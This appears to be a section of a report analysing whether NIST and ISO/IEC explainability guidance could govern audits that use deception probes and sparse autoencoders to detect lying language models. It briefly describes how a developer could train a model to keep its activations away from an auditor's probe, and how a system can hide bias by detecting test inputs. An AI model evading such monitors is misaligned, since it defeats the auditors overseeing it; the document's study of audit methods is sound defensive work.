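In the toy probe from the introduction, h = (2, −1, 0.5) and w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0), so w·h = 2.5 and ‖w‖² = 1.8. Removing h's component along w gives h′ = (0.89, −0.44, −0.89) and makes the probe's weighted sum zero. The analyst then lets the model continue from h′ to see whether it still lies. For a sparse autoencoder, the analyst sets one latent to zero and subtracts its contribution from h. This is a useful test of whether the model relies on the direction, but it doesn't measure how well the probe detects lies.

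Hooker and colleagues removed the important pixels and retrained the system before measuring its accuracy. Without retraining, a system may do worse simply because images with missing pixels look unlike the ones it was trained on. Altered activations can be unfamiliar in the same way, but retraining a large language model for each check would take far too much computation. The analyst can instead retrain the probe on h′, which takes little computation. If the new probe detects lies as well as the old one did, the information was also present along other directions, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

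Sixt and colleagues randomised some of a network's layers and compared the resulting saliency maps. They also compared maps for real labels with maps for random ones. An explanation that looks the same after the model is randomised can't give us much information about the model. This test is the easiest to apply to mechanistic tools, and Lan and colleagues recommend a version of it for them. A probe on a random model may do better than guessing, because even random layers pass on information about the words in the input. A procedure would therefore have to specify how much better the probe must do on the real model.

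Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to inputs and measured how much the explanations changed. An analyst could test a probe similarly by rewording a model's answers without changing whether they are true, then checking that the probe's scores stay about the same. If the probe flags one wording but not another, it is probably responding partly to style.

**Fidelity.** Another approach is to build a simpler model that imitates the system and measure how often the two agree. This works for a sparse autoencoder, because the analyst can run the language model with the approximation ĥ in place of h and compare the outputs. It doesn't work for a deception probe, which predicts whether an answer is a lie rather than what the answer will be, so the analyst needs reliable labels of lies. Burt and Hall's simulated data would suit a probe better. The nearest equivalent to such data is a model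 that researchers have trained to lie on known occasions.

NISTIR 8312 sets no pass mark for any of these tests. For example, if deleting a probe's direction reduces the number of lies from 100 to 60, an analyst could call the explanation either accurate or incomplete.

A developer who knows the test may also be able to defeat it. Phillips and colleagues describe a system Slack and colleagues built that hides its bias on real inputs by detecting the altered inputs LIME uses and responding to them differently. A developer with access to an auditor's probe could similarly train a model to keep its activations away from the probe's direction. An audit procedure would therefore need rules on who may see the probe beforehand.

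### The four principles applied to a deception probe

The auditor in the earlier example wants to know whether a model lied in a set of interviews. A probe scores one answer at 0.9, above the alarm threshold, and the analyst reports the answer as deceptive. Does this result satisfy the four principles?

Whoever applies the principles first has to decide whether the "system" is the language model or the probe. If it is the language model, the model's answer is the output and the probe's score is an explanation from an outside tool. NIST allows for this, since its survey includes post-hoc explanations that other software generates. If the system is the probe, the alarm is the output and needs its own explanation. An auditor would normally care about the language model, so the rest of this example treats the model as the system.

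The score satisfies the Explanation principle because it is evidence related to an output. Almost any other score would too, including the two conflicting scores that the toy response in the introduction received under different token rules.

Whether the score is meaningful depends on the auditor, who may mistake 0.9 for a 90% chance of a lie. Reporting the probe's false-alarm rate and the share of lies it misses would help. NIST's survey also includes a suitable test, in which Lai and Tan asked people to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, with and without explanations from a machine, and compared their accuracy. An audit body could run the same experiment with interview transcripts and probe scores, but it would have to decide for itself how much improvement is enough.

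Explanation Accuracy is the hardest principle to apply. Suppose the analyst tests the probe on 100 lies and 100 honest answers, and it classifies 190 of the 200 correctly. This 95% is the probe's decision accuracy, not its explanation accuracy. The analyst then deletes the probe's direction from the activations and repeats the interviews, and the model still tells 97 of the 100 lies. The direction is a good sign of lying, but the model hardly seems to depend on it to lie.

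One analyst could argue that the probe fails the principle because its score doesn't reflect the reason for the answer, and another that it passes because the score reflects something that happens in the system's process. The final wording supports both arguments, since it allows an explanation to reflect the reason, the process or both. The draft would have made the second argument harder, because it required an explanation to match the process that generated the output. If the probe is used only as an alarm, failing the principle wouldn't trouble me, but a probe that fails shouldn't be said to show *why* the model answered as it did.

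A probe computes a score for any activations, even those from a cake recipe or from a version of the model that the developer has since fine-tuned, so the analyst needs separate checks to satisfy Knowledge Limits. Activations far from all the training examples are like the apple in NIST's bird program, and the analyst could refuse to score them. A score close to the threshold is like the blurry bird, and the analyst could report it as inconclusive. NIST does not specify a distance for the first check or a range of scores for the second.

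It is also unclear whose limits the principle covers. It applies to the system, and if the system is the language model, the probe's limits may fall outside the principle. The Center for Data Innovation's objection is somewhat persuasive here too, because the researcher who trains a probe can't foresee every model and interview that an auditor will use it on. The auditor would therefore have to verify the conditions.

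Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. A label such as "deception" helps with the Meaningful principle because it makes a latent easy to understand. But Explanation Accuracy depends on checking the label, the latent's recall and its causal effect, and NISTIR 8312 doesn't cover those checks.

### The verdict on the six tests

NISTIR 8312 doesn't mention deception probes or sparse autoencoders, but its definitions are broad enough to cover them. A probe score or an active latent is evidence related to a model's output, and Phillips and colleagues also discuss TCAV, a method based on activations.

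NIST's "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" fails the tests on materials and settings because it doesn't specify a model version, training examples or control data, or say how to choose a layer, token rule, dictionary width or threshold. Its account of TCAV also omits the layer and the random images.

"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" comes closest to specifying a procedure for probes with the randomisation studies in its survey, which are similar to the controls such a procedure would need. But Phillips and colleagues report these studies only as other people's research. They don't ask anyone to repeat the studies, and they don't say what result to expect.

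NISTIR 8312 also specifies no error rates or pass marks. The closest it comes to a threshold is the phrase "sufficient confidence", but it doesn't say how much confidence is sufficient or how many examples are needed to measure it. It doesn't list what an analyst must disclose or require a second analyst to repeat the run. An auditor could not enforce even the parts that do apply to probes, because NISTIR 8312 is a research report and sets no requirements.

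## Has NIST gone further since 2021?

Since 2021, NIST has given detailed advice on testing how language models behave, though much of it is still in draft. Its guidance on explaining models has stayed general. It comes closest to addressing model internals in a short list of suggested methods in a 2024 document on generative AI.

### Explanation and interpretation

In April 2021, five months before the final version of the four principles, NIST published *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8367; Broniatowski, 2021). The report separates two terms that computer scientists often use interchangeably. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, usually in technical detail. An interpretation is what the output means for the user's decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be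 that the software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

By these definitions, a probe's alarm supports an interpretation ("someone should check this answer") but isn't an explanation, because it doesn't describe how the model produced the answer. Broniatowski also advises designers who present results graphically to add context such as base rates and thresholds, which would help with probe scores too. Suppose a probe flags 80% of lies and 1% of honest answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, it flags 80 lies and 99 honest answers, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct.

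Broniatowski argues that a correlation cannot support a causal claim without a comparison such as an experimental control group. In one set of hospital records, for example, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. Models trained on the records learned to associate asthma with lower risk. A probe's accuracy is also this kind of correlation, so by Broniatowski's argument it cannot support a causal claim on its own.

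Broniatowski also discusses topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. People read the top words in each group and name the topic, much as analysts label the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Broniatowski cites research in which people had difficulty interpreting some topics. He notes that developers have tested topics on non-experts who don't know how the algorithm works, and he recommends evaluating this approach for other kinds of model. An audit body could test the labels of latents in the same way.

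NISTIR 8367 (2021) is a final research report that sets no requirements and doesn't supply a finished measure of explainability. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues were still working on such a measure, using psychometric tests.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use in January 2023. *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a proposal to adapt the framework for Canada, summarises its four functions for managing risk (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and its seven characteristics of trustworthy systems, including "Explainable and Interpretable". NIST defines these two terms much as Broniatowski does. Explainability concerns the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output given its purpose.

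NIST divides each function into outcomes for an organisation to achieve. In Measure 2.9, the outcome on explanation, the organisation explains, validates and documents its model, and interprets the output in context. NIST leaves the method open, so a bank could meet this outcome by printing out a decision tree, or a laboratory by using a probe at any layer.

In a companion Playbook, NIST suggests actions for each outcome. For Measure 2.9, it suggests using several explanation methods, testing the explanations for properties such as fidelity, consistency and robustness, and asking users whether the explanations are clear. Fidelity is close to the principle of explanation accuracy. NIST offers the Playbook as suggestions rather than a checklist, and doesn't state how much fidelity is enough.

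NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems such as language models. For Measure 2.9, NIST suggests that organisations apply explanation methods and document the results. Its examples are analysis of embeddings, counterfactual prompts, gradient-based attributions, surrogate models, and occlusion (hiding part of the input).

Two of these examples involve a model's internal computation. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words or passages inside a model, so an analyst could reasonably count a probe as an analysis of embeddings. Gradient-based attributions use rates of change like those in TCAV. This is the most direct support for mechanistic tools in NIST's final guidance, but it is only a few words in a list of examples. An analyst would still have to choose the layer, training data and threshold.

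### Guidance on testing behaviour

NIST's more recent guidance on evaluation comes mainly from its centre for testing advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Its AI 800 series includes drafts and published reports.

The first document, AI 800-1, covers the deliberate misuse of powerful models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page updated in January 2025, lists it as a second public draft. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a set of tasks and grades its answers. CAISI released the initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

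AI 800-3, published in February 2026, is about the statistics of benchmark results. In it, NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate the difficulty of each question as well as a model's overall accuracy. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

A model with a = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with d = 0 and a 27% chance with d = 2. NIST tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it could measure uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. The approach could also help an auditor compare two probes that different laboratories tested on different sets of lies, because it could account for one set being harder, provided that the sets had some lies in common.

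AI 800-4 is about monitoring AI systems after deployment. NIST describes it as a collection of findings from workshops and a literature review. Outside the series, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft four-stage method for designing custom evaluations. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation starts from its own objectives and chooses tests and tools to suit them. The tools could include a probe, but the framework does not explain how to run one.

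### How a benchmark evaluation works

The closest NIST has come to an operating procedure is AI 800-2. In July 2026, an international group of government bodies that includes the United States published guidance based on the draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is meant for third-party evaluators and describes most of the same steps. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions would:

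1. State the purpose of the evaluation, define precisely what it will measure, and list what it leaves out.
2. Survey existing benchmarks, inspect their questions, and check whether they are too easy, too few or likely to have been in the model's training data.
3. Write a protocol that fixes the questions, the prompt format, the way of querying the model and the scoring.
4. Adjust the prompts if the aim is to find the best the model can do, and record what changed, why, and how it affected the results.
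5. Write the code, run the evaluation, track the results and look for bugs.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, describes a further stage of AI 800-2 that covers analysis and reporting. In this stage, NIST advises evaluators to quantify the uncertainty in their results, share the details of the evaluation, and qualify their claims. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

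Suppose the model answers 140 of 200 science questions correctly. Its accuracy is 70%, and the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%. NIST identifies two sources of this uncertainty. The evaluator could have drawn different questions, and the model could answer the same question differently on another run.

The Princeton researchers argue that an average can hide unreliable behaviour. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks might always fail on the same 30%, or might fail on different tasks each time. They recommend running every task several times and reporting how much the outcomes vary. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times.

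### Would these rules work for a probe?

CAISI did not write AI 800-2 for probes. According to the passage the Princeton researchers quote, the draft focuses on capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to "other behavioral properties of models". The International Network's guidance is narrower and excludes evaluations of a model's propensities, meaning how likely it is to behave in a certain way. A tendency to lie is a propensity, so a lie-detection audit would fall outside the Network's guidance even if it used no internal data.

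Several of the rules would still help. An analyst who had to define "lying" precisely and distinguish it from related behaviours would have reason to check whether the probe had learned to detect disobedience instead. The rule on recording adjustments would make it harder to try 360 probes and report only the best one. The International Network also recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. An analyst could check a probe's alarms this way if the judges had enough information to know which answers were lies.

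The rule on comparability is harder to apply to probes. The International Network wants evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare. Evaluators can give two language models the same science test, but they have to train a separate probe for each model, so any difference in the probe results could come from the models or from the probes. The closest alternative is to use the same training examples and the same rules for choosing the layer and threshold, but neither document sets these.

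The advice on uncertainty would also miss an important source of variation. A benchmark result varies with the questions and the model's answers, but a probe result also varies with the probe's training. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained most of the differences in performance between their probes. Suppose one analyst's probe catches 140 of 200 lies, and another analyst's probe, trained with different instructions, catches 100 of the same 200. The confidence intervals are about 64% to 76% and 43% to 57%. Both analysts calculated their intervals correctly, but neither interval contains the other's result. A rule for probes would have to fix the training set or require analysts to train several probes and report the spread.

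Wrong labels can also distort a probe's error rates. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* reports a similar problem in a customer-service benchmark, where mistakes in the answer key made some models look overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors, almost every model became better at predicting its own failures. Suppose that 74 of 10,000 answers labelled "honest" are really lies, and that a probe flags 80% of lies and 1% of honest answers. It will flag about 59 of the mislabelled lies and 99 of the honest answers. The analyst would record a false-alarm rate of 1.6% instead of 1%, so the probe would fail an audit with a 1% limit even though it meets that limit.

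PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes another NIST programme, AITE, which addresses the problem of leaked test data by testing models on data they haven't seen. It will begin with models that process both images and text. Unseen data would also be useful for testing probes. If an audit body kept the lies in its test set secret until an analyst had submitted a finished probe and threshold, the analyst could not keep adjusting the probe until it passed.

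### Drafts for the standards bodies

In March 2025, NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are early texts for standards bodies to develop further. The first two topics are testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. It then submits the result to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If both committees accept a text as a new project, SC 42 can change it, and NIST will be one of many contributors.

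A procedure for probes would fit most naturally in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), but the draft rules out technical instructions on the grounds that "the field is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point". NIST plans a general framework instead, with an appendix that lists common methods and their inputs, outputs, strengths and weaknesses. At the end of July 2026, NIST's project web page still listed the testing draft as an outline.

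Even so, NIST's outline defines "testing" strictly, as measuring a defined characteristic by a specified and repeatable procedure. "Evaluation" is broader and includes less strict methods. By these definitions, an analyst who is free to choose a probe's layer and training examples is evaluating a model, not testing it. NIST also states that organisations would have to turn concepts such as "explainable/interpretable" into measurable variables, but it doesn't suggest any for that concept.

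The documentation draft is further along. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) include requirements marked by "shall" in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, published in July as AI 300-1, but stress that the requirements have no regulatory force.

Their basic template for a model has eight main fields, and only the one that identifies the model is mandatory. A more detailed default version has an optional field for explainability and interpretability, which covers efforts to ensure people can understand, interpret and "counterfactually" reason about the model's outputs. Another optional field, on third-party evaluation, includes space to state whether the evaluator had "white-box" access, which usually means access to the model's internals. Neither field calls for results from a probe or sparse autoencoder.

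A developer could also fill in the template for the probe itself, since Amironesei and Dunietz cover predictive machine learning models of any type. The default version recommends describing the training data. But describing the training procedure and its settings is optional, so the developer could leave out the regularisation strength and still conform.

Amironesei and Dunietz allow stricter rules to be added. Any interested party may write a "profile", which adapts the template to a particular use and can add mandatory fields. A profile for deception probes could require fields for the layer, token rule, training instructions and threshold. This would improve reporting, although analysts could still choose the settings. The profile would also depend on the draft getting through the process in SC 42. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 and described the next revision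 as "possibly final".

### Interpretability and CAISI

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a technology development programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Such a programme could succeed without producing any instructions for auditors.

CAISI's public work since then has mostly concerned other kinds of evaluation. In April 2026, it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST also announced a research agreement between CAISI and the non-profit organisation OpenMined, and another under which CAISI will help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies buy. None of these is a procedure for reading activations. CAISI may be doing interpretability research that it has not turned into guidance, but an auditor could not yet use that research as a standard.

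### The verdict on the six tests

| Test | Closest provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the tool | AI 600-1 suggests analysis of embeddings and gradient-based attributions | Final, voluntary |
| Fixes the materials | AI 300-1 requires enough information to identify the model, and its default profile recommends describing the training data | Draft |
| Fixes the settings | AI 300-1 has an optional field for training settings | Draft |
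| Demands control runs | NISTIR 8367 explains why causal claims need a comparison | Final, research only |
| Sets error rates and a pass mark | AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 cover uncertainty but set no pass mark for a probe | Draft and published report |
| Prescribes reporting and a repeat run | AI 800-2 advises evaluators to share details and data | Draft, voluntary |

The Generative AI Profile partly passes the first test because its list of examples is broad enough to include probes. The other provisions don't meet the remaining five tests. The testing outline and the templates in AI 300-1 have no entry for probes, sparse autoencoders or activations, and the abstract of the TEVV-Athlon draft doesn't mention them either. Of these documents, only AI 300-1 has "shall" requirements that an auditor could check, and they govern what a developer writes about a model.

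## What does ISO/IEC TS 6254 specify?

TS 6254 is a guide to choosing explanation methods. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, but this one's stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance. Its definitions are the most useful part for an auditor because they offer a fairly exact way to decide whether a probe's score is an explanation. A score alone usually isn't one, because it shows that information is present in the model but not that the information led to the answer.

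### Scope and structure

According to its scope, ISO/IEC TS 6254 "describes approaches and methods" that researchers, companies, policy makers, end users and others can apply to meet their own explainability objectives, and gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC published the 69-page first edition in September 2025 and sells it for 204 Swiss francs.

TS 6254 uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for methods that people also discuss under the names "interpretability" and sometimes "transparency". In the introduction, ISO/IEC calls its list of these methods non-exhaustive and offers it to organisations that have to comply with regulations. A company could cite TS 6254 when telling a regulator why it chose a particular method, but the citation would show only that the method is of a recognised kind, not that it works.

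TS 6254 has one normative reference, meaning a document whose content can form part of its requirements. It is ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary of AI concepts, which supplies the life cycle stages and the roles of the people involved. Because it is a vocabulary, it can define a role such as "AI auditor" but not which layer the auditor's probe should use. In the free sample of TS 6254, which ends early in Clause 6, the word "shall" appears only in a notice about patents.

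The contents list shows how ISO/IEC divides the pages after the opening definitions:

| Part | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 6 | Objectives of developers, users, auditors, regulators and others | 6–9 |
| Clause 7 | Explainability at each stage of a system's life cycle | 9–15 |
| Clause 8 | Properties for classifying explanation methods | 15–23 |
| Clause 9 | Catalogue of methods | 23–47 |
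| Annex A | Extent of explainability and its relation to similar concepts | 48–50 |
| Annex B | Illustration of the methods' properties | 51–60 |
| Annex C | Concerns and limitations | 61–64 |

In Clause 6, ISO/IEC points out that different people need different explanations. A developer can modify the system, so an explanation of its inner workings is useful. A loan applicant gets more from an explanation that focuses on what they understand and can control. ISO/IEC accepts that an explanation for the applicant may put comprehension ahead of "faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". That is reasonable for the applicant, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model lied needs a faithful explanation. The passage on auditors' objectives must be short, because it shares page 8 with passages on seven other groups.

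Clause 7 covers a system's life cycle from inception to retirement. Subclause 7.4.2, on evaluating the explainability component, starts on page 11 and the next subclause starts on page 13, which leaves about two pages on how to check explanations of every kind. The subclauses on deployment, monitoring, continuous validation and re-evaluation all begin on page 14. An auditor would want detailed rules for these later stages, since Duan found that fine-tuning a model often makes an existing probe less accurate.

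In Clause 8, ISO/IEC classifies methods by the need they serve, the form of the explanation, the technical approach and the technical constraints. The needs include the audience's expertise and the explanation's completeness and depth. The forms include numeric, textual and example-based. By the ordinary meaning of those words, a probe score is numeric, a latent's label is textual, and the passages that activate the latent most are examples. The classification would help an auditor choose a form for a given reader, but not check whether an explanation is correct.

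The catalogue in Clause 9 has four main groups of methods, followed by a page on explaining data:

- **Empirical analysis**, which includes error analysis, special test datasets and ablation.
- **Post hoc methods**, which analysts apply to a finished model. Some explain a single prediction, and others explain how the model makes predictions in general.
- **Inherently interpretable components**, such as models that people can read directly.
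- **Architecture- and task-driven methods**, which include building a system to produce a rationale along with its answer.

Post hoc methods take up about nine pages, more than any other group. ISO/IEC labels all three annexes "informative", so an organisation can claim conformity without following them.

### Does the catalogue include probes?

Mechanistic tools would fit most naturally in Clause 9.2.5, Clause 9.3.2 or Annex B. Clause 9.2.5 is on ablation, which usually means removing part of a system and measuring what changes. Clause 9.3.2 is on global post hoc methods, and TCAV would fit there because it measures how a concept influences a network's decisions across a whole class of images. Annex B might use a probe as an illustration.

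The public parts of TS 6254 and its draft don't show whether any of these passages mentions probing, concept vectors or dictionaries. The list of abbreviations has only five entries, two of them for versions of the contrastive explanations method, which looks for small changes that would alter a model's decision. It has no entry for TCAV or sparse autoencoders, but it also has none for LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, so a method's absence from the list is weak evidence that the catalogue omits it.

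The page numbers limit how much detail the standard can contain. Clause 9.2.5, on ablation, is less than a page long, because it and the next subclause both start on page 26. Clause 9.3.2 covers all global post hoc methods in about four pages. That is enough to introduce several methods well, but hardly enough to also specify the training text, rules for layers and tokens, controls and pass marks for each one.

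### Rationales and justifications

ISO/IEC considers an AI system explainable if a particular group of people can understand the reasons for what it does. A reason can be a rationale or a justification, and an explanation expresses either one in a way that people can understand.

A rationale for a decision identifies at least one cause that affected the system when it made that decision. A justification gives enough information to choose that decision over the alternatives, whether or not the system used that information.

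In the bank example from the discussion of NIST's principles, the system rejected a loan application because of the applicant's address but gave low income as the reason. Suppose the bank's policy is to reject everyone who earns less than 20,000 a year, and this applicant earns 15,000. The address is the rationale, but low income is a justification because it is enough to choose rejection under that policy. "Your income is too low" is therefore an explanation as ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines the term, even though it fails NIST's Explanation Accuracy principle.

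Justifications are useful because, as ISO/IEC notes, people who act on a system's decisions often want to justify their own actions to others. A doctor giving a patient a serious diagnosis needs grounds that make medical sense, and the patient may not care which pixels the software relied on.

An audit has a different purpose. ISO/IEC says that explainability can help people, for example, to find the causes of an incorrect decision, make sure that the system decided for the right reasons, and strengthen confidence in it. Only a rationale can serve the first two aims, because both depend on what the system actually used. A justification can strengthen confidence even in a system that doesn't deserve it. The low-income explanation might reassure the applicant about a system that bases its decisions on people's addresses. The March 2025 draft shows that ISO/IEC (2025) had this kind of danger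 in mind, since its annex on limitations has headings for "excessive persuasion", over-interpretation and confirmation bias.

"Behavioural accuracy" is the closest of the 30 defined terms to a measure of correctness. ISO/IEC defines it as how well the system's actual decisions match the outcomes an explanation leads to. The definition has no formula, but the natural one is the share of cases that match. Suppose the bank's income rule and its address-based system agree on 95 of 100 applicants, because most people with low incomes live in the same districts. The income explanation then has a behavioural accuracy of 95% even though the system never used income, so an explanation can score highly without being a rationale.

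### Is a probe score an explanation?

In the running example, an auditor wants to know whether a model lied, and a probe gives one of the model's answers a score of 0.9. "This answer is probably a lie" describes the answer but doesn't give a reason for it. The reason would have to be the stronger claim that the model gave this answer because of the internal state that the probe detects.

That claim is a rationale only if the internal state is a cause. ISO/IEC defines a cause as any circumstance that can lead to a given decision. One kind of cause is the presence or value of a "factor", a property that the system considers in its decision process and that can affect the decision. A probe score is evidence that a property is present, but it doesn't show that the model considers the property or that the property can affect the answer.

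Suppose a toy model's activations have two entries, which are both 2 when the model is about to lie and both −2 when it is about to tell the truth. The model lies if the first entry is positive. It ignores the second entry, which only records whether the prompt contained the word "deceptive". Probe A uses the first entry, with w = (1, 0), and probe B uses the second, with w = (0, 1). Both have b = 0.

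| Activations | Score from A | Score from B | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), unaltered | 0.88 | 0.88 | Lies |
| (−2, −2), unaltered | 0.12 | 0.12 | Tells the truth |
| (2, −2), analyst changed the second entry | 0.88 | 0.12 | Lies |
| (−2, 2), analyst changed the first entry | 0.12 | 0.88 | Tells the truth |

The two probes always give the same score on unaltered answers, so ordinary test data can't distinguish them. The last two rows show that only A's entry affects the answer. Probe B still detects lies perfectly as long as the two entries change together, but its score can't support a rationale.

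When a probe uses activations from the model's reply to a follow-up question, those activations come after the answer, so they can't have caused it, although they may contain information about what did. A probe that averages over the answer's own tokens has a milder form of the same problem. By the last few tokens, the model is also processing the words it has already written, so the probe may be detecting the lie in the text rather than the state that led to it.

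On a literal reading of ISO/IEC TS 6254, a bare probe score can form part of an explanation, as part of a justification. Suppose an auditor knows that the model deleted a file and asks it, "Did you delete the file?" If the probe correctly signals a lie, the model must have answered "no". The alarm and the known facts are together sufficient to choose "no" over "yes", which is all ISO/IEC requires of a justification.

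The argument fails for most other questions. If the auditor asks, "Why did you delete the file?", the model could give countless false answers, and an alarm doesn't single out any of them. It would be odd if the status of a probe score depended on how the auditor phrased the question. Even for yes-or-no questions, behavioural accuracy adds nothing to the probe's ordinary accuracy, because a probe that classifies 95 of 100 answers correctly also leads to the right "yes" or "no" in 95 cases.

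An auditor would do better to treat a score without a rationale as evidence that an answer is a lie, and to use the word "explanation" only for a rationale supported by causal evidence.

### What a causal test adds

To test whether a probe's direction affects the model's answers, an analyst could:

1. Choose questions to which the model gives false answers, and record the activations at the probe's layer just before each answer begins.
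2. Change the component along the probe's direction to the level typical of honest answers, and leave the rest of the activations alone.
3. Let the model continue from the altered activations, and count the lies.
4. Repeat the test with changes of the same size along random directions.

If s is the average value of w·h on honest answers, the change in step 2 is:

h′ = h + ((s − w·h)/‖w‖²) w

For the three-entry toy probe used earlier, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0), w·h = 2.5 and ‖w‖² = 1.8. If s = 0.7, the formula subtracts one copy of w, which gives h′ = (1.2, −0.6, −0.5). The probe's score falls from 0.73 to 0.31. The formula guarantees this fall, so the evidence has to come from what the model does next.

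Suppose the model originally lied on all 100 questions. After the change along the probe's direction it lies on 40, and after the random changes it lies on 97 on average. Altering the activations at all seems to remove about three lies, so the probe's direction probably accounts for most of the other 57. The analyst can offer the rationale that the state the probe detects contributed to the model's lies. If the model had still lied on 97 questions after the change along the probe's direction, the analyst would have no grounds for that claim.

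The result covers the interviews as a group, which ISO/IEC distinguishes from explaining one answer. A rationale for a single decision identifies causes that did affect it, while a rationale that isn't about a specific decision identifies causes that *can* affect past or future decisions. The model kept lying on 40 of the 100 questions, so the group result doesn't reliably explain any one answer. To explain the answer to question 37, the analyst has to run the test on that question, several times if the model's answers vary from run to run.

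The distinction also applies to sparse autoencoders. He and colleagues increased the activation of latents for refusal and found that the model refused more. This is evidence that the latents can lead to refusals, which is enough for a general rationale. To show that a latent caused a particular refusal, an analyst would have to turn the latent off in the same conversation and see whether the model still refuses.

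A test in which the output doesn't change is harder to interpret because, as ISO/IEC observes, there are often several influential paths from input to output. Suppose a model lies if either of two entries is positive, and both are. If an analyst changes only one entry at a time, the model will still lie and the analyst will find no cause. But either entry could lead to the lie by itself, so both are causes under the definition in TS 6254. The analyst would have to change both together to see an effect.

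A causal test also doesn't establish what the direction represents. A direction that affects lying might represent role-play, reluctance to disappoint the user or obedience to an instruction. The analyst still needs control data like that in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* before calling it "deception".

### "Behaviour", "feature" and "black box"

ISO/IEC defines behaviour as any observable effect of a decision process, such as a decision or the system's preferences among possible outcomes. Activations are part of the process that produces these effects, so they don't seem to be behaviour themselves. If a probe for lying gives a high score while the model tells the truth, there is no lie to explain. But if the model came close to lying, for example by giving the false answer a probability of 45% and the true one 55%, that preference is behaviour, and an auditor could reasonably ask for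 the reasons behind it.

The word "feature" is more likely to cause confusion. ISO/IEC defines it as a measurable property of an object or event, such as a loan applicant's income. In research on sparse autoencoders, a feature is usually a direction in activation space. Suppose a contract requires developers to report "the five features that contributed most to each decision". One developer might list five words from the prompt, and another might list five autoencoder latents. Both would comply under their own definitions, but an auditor couldn't compare their reports.

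ISO/IEC also defines a "feature-based explanation" as one based on the model's input features. A note adds that these may differ from what the user typed, because the input can pass through several layers of processing first. An analyst could stretch the note to cover latents by treating the upper half of a language model as a separate model whose inputs are the activations from the lower half. "Factor" is a better word for a latent that has passed a causal test, because it covers any property that the system considers and that can affect the decision.

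TS 6254 also separates two meanings of "black box". A closed box is a system from which people can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is one whose structure or content doesn't show its decision process in an intelligible way, and ISO/IEC notes that a structure of millions of parameters isn't usually intelligible. Probes and sparse autoencoders are meant for opaque boxes. They require the model's activations, so an auditor can't use them on a closed box, such as a model the auditor can reach only through its public interface.

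An auditor who uses TS 6254 together with NIST's reports needs to be careful with the word "interpretation." In TS 6254, an interpretation is what a person arrives at by understanding a rationale or justification. "Someone should check this answer" is therefore not an interpretation of a probe's alarm under TS 6254, because it contains no reason for the answer, although it is one by Broniatowski's definition.

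### From proposal to publication

TS 6254 took about four and a half years to develop. *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*, a web page from the UK's AI Standards Hub, lists 11 February 2021 as the start of the pre-draft stage and 16 June 2023 as the start of the draft stage.

Between those dates, the Hub held a workshop on the definitions with two experts from the SC 42 working group that was writing the text. AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* reports that participants proposed defining explainability for algorithms as a system's ability to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior" without long delay. This would have ruled out the bank's explanation, because low income was not the real reason. It would also have ruled out an auditor's probe, because the system has to produce the reasons itself.

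The published definition is looser on both points. ISO/IEC dropped the requirement that the system produce its own reasons, and states that explainability includes some analysis and visualisation methods as well as explanations from the system. This suits audits better, since an auditor has little reason to rely on explanations from a system suspected of deception. But the definition also omits the word "correctly", which matters because it allows justifications.

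After the workshop, a commenter on the AI Standards Hub's website argued that a model is interpretable only if experts can fairly easily predict its output. Adam Leon Smith, one of the two experts, replied that the working group would probably find this untrue in some cases. The published text defines a similar idea separately as "simulatability", the ability of people to apply the given criteria mentally and obtain the output. A person could do this for a probe with three weights but not for one with thousands.

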